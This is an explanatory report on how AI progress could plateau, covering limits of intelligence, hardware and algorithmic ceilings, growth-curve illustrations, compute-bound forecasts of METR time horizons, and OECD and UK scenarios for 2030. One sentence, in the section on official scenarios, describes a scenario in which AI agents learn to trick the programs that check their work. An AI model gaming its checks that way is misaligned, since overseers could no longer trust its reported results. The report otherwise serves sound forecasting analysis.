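Intelligence may also have a maximum. A tic-tac-toe program that already follows the best strategy can't improve with a faster computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computation, so programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. Hutter helped develop a formal measure that scores an agent from 0 to 1 by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, and on this measure even unlimited hardware couldn't raise intelligence above that score.

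Even when a score has an upper limit, further gains could make a large or small practical difference. Hutter shows that replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) makes the same progress grow towards infinity, since 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. He finds the original scale more natural for chess, but says a tiny advantage near the top might decide who wins a contest for power.

Hutter also considered a virtual society of intelligent agents with a fixed amount of computation. He thought an intelligence explosion there was implausible, even if the society's algorithms improved. His view is similar to that of people who think a fixed stock of chips would stall AI progress, but he gives little argument for it, and he wrote before there was any data on how quickly algorithms for modern AI improve.

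How far machines could surpass people depends on where people stand on such a scale. Hutter sees no good reason to think people are near the top. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people are more intelligent than dogs, so he finds it plausible that machines could be much more intelligent than people. But he cannot rule out that people are close to the best achievable. In that case, machines made of computronium would mainly be faster and have more information. They could still do centuries of research in a year, wherever the research did not have to wait for the outside world.

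## What a plateau would look like

Physical limits would allow effective compute on Earth to grow by about 24 orders of magnitude, but AI progress could level off long before reaching that point because several other plausible limits are far lower.

### Ceilings below the physical limit

The highest ceiling on Ord's list is the limit of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn how the world works, would lose some games from a bad enough starting position, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The next is the limit of intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a mind that runs on one star's energy may be less intelligent than one that runs on a galaxy's.

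Two lower ceilings come from particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, which Ord calls a limit of the hardware paradigm. The best possible neural network may also fall far short of the best program that could run on the same chips, which is a limit of the algorithmic paradigm. Ord adds that AI may lack training data for skills that people rarely put into words, and that flaws in the first self-improving system could stop self-improvement even earlier.

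These lower ceilings could stop progress far below the physical limit. Ho and colleagues' typical estimate is that conventional silicon could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, software could improve a millionfold. The combined gain would be a factor of 2 × 10^8. An acceleration that reached both limits without adding chips would end nearly 16 orders of magnitude below the physical limit on Earth.

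Different accelerations could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence. Ord notes that some people discuss the end point as if it were a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine, which may be a poor guide to what AI could do after an intelligence explosion.

Progress can also reach a speed limit. Growth becomes linear if capability can rise by only a fixed amount each year, and exponential if it can rise by only a fixed percentage. Capability keeps growing in both cases, but its percentage growth rate stops rising.

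### Three curves from the same start

The curves in this table are illustrations, not forecasts. In all three, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace in Chan and colleagues' example.

| Months | Each doubling takes 1.31 times as long as the last | Steady pace | Each doubling takes 0.76 times as long, up to a ceiling of 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4× | 2.5× | 2.7× |
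| 12 | 4.6× | 6.3× | 13× |
| 18 | 7.9× | 16× | 1,000× |
| 36 | 24× | 256× | 1,000× |
| 60 | 66× | about 10,000× | 1,000× |

At six months, ordinary measurement error would hide the differences between the curves. The accelerating curve reaches its ceiling and stops after about 18 months, but the steady curve, which keeps growing, needs 45 months to catch up. The slowing curve would take more than 16 years to reach 1,000×.

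Davidson and Houlden give a rule for building such curves. Each doubling takes

2^(q(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last, where q is the number of times the pace doubles when the parallel workforce doubles. At the top of their range, with q = 0.6, the slowing curve needs an r of about 0.6 and the accelerating one an r of about 2.9. At their median, q = 0.3, no value of r would let a doubling take less than 81% as long as the one before. The accelerating curve is therefore an optimistic case.

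Its sudden stop is also artificial. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily towards zero as software nears its limit, and most of the slowdown comes near the end. With q = 0.3, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last when r is 0.5, 2.3 times as long when r is 0.2, and 6.5 times as long when r is 0.1.

### Early fading

The slowing curve represents an acceleration that fades early. Progress jumps when AI takes over much of the research, but each further doubling takes longer than the last. This happens when r is below 1, or when extra AI labour reaches the limit set by a fixed number of experiments.

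Without an initial jump, a 66-fold gain over five years would equal less than two years of recent progress, since effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. If automation made research eight times as fast at the outset, which is Davidson and Houlden's median, the same gain would take seven and a half months. After five years, software would have improved about 8,500-fold, nearly as much as at the steady pace without a jump.

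The fast period might last months and be followed by years of slower gains. By then, AI would probably be somewhat better than the systems that first automated research, and much cheaper to run. More chips could speed progress up again. So could a discovery that made many new improvements easy to find, as the Transformer did for language models.

### Progress at the pace of compute

If every advance needs more experiments and larger training runs, AI progress settles at a rate that depends on how fast compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what this would mean for METR's time horizon.

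They assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Extra AI researchers add nothing, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon follows

growth of time horizon = ε · (1 + r) · growth of compute

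where ε measures how strongly training compute affects the horizon when algorithms stay the same. Their estimate of ε is 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

With the cited value of 0.95 for r, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

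Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for the balance between model size and data. The largest models gained somewhat less than a straight line would predict. Many of the time horizons were estimated indirectly from other benchmarks, so the test is only a rough check.

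The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, as reported by The Information. Compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028, then grows more slowly. In the forecast, this slowdown delays AI reaching a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. If the returns to compute also shrink with scale, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

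The assumption about AI labour is the most open to doubt. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also predicted that compute limits would slow the trend, but that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. It expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. By May 2026, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, so a model that leaves out AI labour may soon stop being accurate.

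This course has no fixed end and could last for decades if the supply of chips kept growing. AI could eventually become far more capable than it is now. Progress would speed up if chips were supplied faster or if laboratories had methods for testing ideas with much less compute.

### A spurt that stalls

Progress may also come in the spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, which end when the parts of training that AI cannot improve hold back the rest. Suppose training consists of two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and AI can improve only the second. Their compute costs add up, so total efficiency A follows

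1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

However large A₂ becomes, A can never exceed A₁. How much that allows depends on how much of the compute the second process uses at the start:

| Improvement in the second process | Overall gain if it starts with 50% of the compute | Overall gain if it starts with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 9.2× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 10× |

The feedback weakens as the spurt goes on. A 1% improvement in the second process raises total efficiency by 1% times that process's current share of the compute. If the share starts at 50%, a tenfold improvement reduces it to 9%, which makes the feedback less than a fifth as strong.

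Early data from a spurt could look like the start of an explosion. Suppose the second process initially uses 90% of the compute and AI doubles that process's efficiency every two months. Total efficiency rises 4.7-fold in the first six months, 1.9-fold in the next six, and only 1.1-fold in the six after that.

A spurt can also end because the process AI is improving has little room left to improve. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, raising that to 90% would bring a 1.8× gain and leave only 1.1× for all later work.

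The most likely bottleneck is research that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of designing new architectures. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that models that train on their own output improve where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and do worse elsewhere. In a study of nine models translating literature, revising the drafts mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently.

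Nearly all the methods in the survey improve a system against a fixed external standard, so the improvement levels off. Chen and colleagues contrast this with open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes the standard it uses to judge itself. The survey could cover only published work, and the most advanced methods may belong to companies that do not publish them.

A stalled spurt would probably last months. It would leave AI very good at programming and other tasks with clear results, but much less improved at work that needs broader judgement. Growth would resume if AI or people improved whatever was holding the rest back. Progress might then go through several spurts, with a pause after each.

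### A jump that ends with today's chips and methods

If r starts well above 1, software could improve enormously before current methods reach their limit. The accelerating curve stops at 1,000×, but the improvement could be larger. Davidson and Houlden use Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research's estimate of what a millionfold increase in effective compute might bring. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as a person. It would end with 30 million far more capable ones that think 120 times as fast as a person.

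AI progress could level off while still far from the physical limits. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly between 1930 and 1960, then stayed at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. Faster flight was physically possible but impractical for passengers.

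Software progress would probably level off first, perhaps within a year or two. Chips would take longer to approach the limits of silicon because factories would have to produce each new generation. AI capability could therefore jump, pause, and then rise more slowly for years as companies replaced their hardware.

To go much further on the same amount of energy, researchers would need a different kind of computer or a different way for machines to learn. Millions of superhuman researchers might find one quickly, which would make the plateau short, but it could still last years if the new approach needed new factories. Building more chips of the existing kind would also raise capability, but only as fast as factories and power plants could expand.

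### A plateau near the physical limits

AI would have to get past each of the lower ceilings in turn to come close to the physical limits. Even if effective compute kept growing at its recent pace, reaching the limit on Earth would take about 24 years, and delays at the lower ceilings could make it take much longer.

No one knows how intelligent AI would become with that much computation. Growth could resume if machines collected energy in space, but growth beyond the Solar System would be slow, so this plateau could last far longer than the others.

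### Telling the courses apart

A slowdown in the best models' scores fits any of the five courses. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how efficiency changes when training compute stays the same, and what happens when a laboratory adds many chips.

| Course | Efficiency at constant training compute | Effect of many more chips | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fading | Still rises, but each doubling takes longer | Progress speeds up for a while | The AI workforce grows faster than the results it produces |
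| Pace of compute | Rises slowly, or only as experiments increase | Capability grows faster, roughly in proportion | Late data centres lead to late improvements in models |
| Stalled spurt | Jumps, then flattens | Small, unless the stalled part needs compute | Some parts of training improve greatly while others do not change |
| Jump to the limit of current methods | Rises ever faster, then flattens | Capability rises, but efficiency does not | Laboratories with different methods stop at similar levels |
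| Physical limits | Stays flat | Little room to add any | Computers operate close to the minimum energy per operation |

Some of these signs would appear only inside companies. A company might also decide not to release its best model, so public scores could level off while private ones kept rising.

Scores may level off because the test cannot measure further progress. METR's tasks take people at most about 16 hours, so they cannot show whether a model's time horizon is 50 hours or 500. Scores on an ordinary benchmark cannot go above 100%, and mistakes in the answer key can make them level off before that.

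Small gains near the top can also matter a lot. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake at any step ruins it:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The last improvement looks like a plateau on a benchmark of single steps, where it adds less than one percentage point, but it more than doubles the success rate on the whole task. Evidence of a real plateau would have to come from new tests that the best models often fail, and later models trained with more compute would have to do no better on them.

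### Official scenarios for 2030

Governments and international bodies have begun to plan for a possible plateau. In an OECD working paper that does not represent the organization's official views, Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios. They consulted experts and extended existing trends, including METR's.

| Scenario | What the best AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Software tasks that take a person about 4 hours |
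| Progress slows | Software tasks that take a person about 2 days |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all kinds of task |

They considered the evidence too weak to exclude any of these scenarios and gave no probabilities. For the slowing scenario, they assumed that each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the last, which is almost the same as the slowing curve above. They compared this scenario to the search for antibiotics, where discoveries came quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as existing methods ran out of easy finds.

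The scenarios are based on evidence up to October 2025, and AI has already passed the lowest one. Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with 4 hours in the stalled scenario. It has also reached the 2 days in the slowing scenario, if those are eight-hour working days. Progress could still stall before 2030, but AI would be more capable than the stalled scenario suggests.

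The scenarios also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. So agreement between the safety report and the scenarios is not independent evidence that a plateau is plausible.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* sets out five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. In the slowed group, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Unlike the OECD paper, *AI Scenarios 2030* has no separate group for a complete stall.

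The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which progress plateaus because good training data runs short in 2026 and AI agents learn to trick the programs that check their work instead of mastering the tasks. This resembles a stalled spurt. American investment also stalls in the scenario, but in reality the largest technology companies increased their spending sharply in 2026.

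None of these scenarios goes far enough to test the higher ceilings. In 2030, a jump that ended in 2029 could look the same as a long acceleration still under way.

### Cheaper AI after the frontier stops

AI could keep changing the economy after the best models stopped improving. In the stalled scenario, Hobbs and colleagues expect companies to keep making existing AI easier to use and building it into more products. In the Centre for Future Generations' plateau, developers turn to smaller, cheaper models that run on local computers and suit particular languages.

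Efficiency could also keep rising without making the best models any better. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls 3.2-fold a year. If that continued for five years, the same chips could run about 340 times as many copies of the model. If prices fell at the same rate, work that cost $1,000 would then cost about $3.

Low prices would make the same model more useful. A model that solves a problem half the time could try ten times, and if the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 99.9% of cases. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right, so the gains would again be largest in work that is easy to check. Low prices would also let more copies of the model do AI research, which might eventually end the plateau.

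The compute needed for a given ability could not fall forever. Davidson and Houlden think there may be much less room to reduce it than to get more ability from the same compute. They point out that no method could train a human-level AI with only the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single token.
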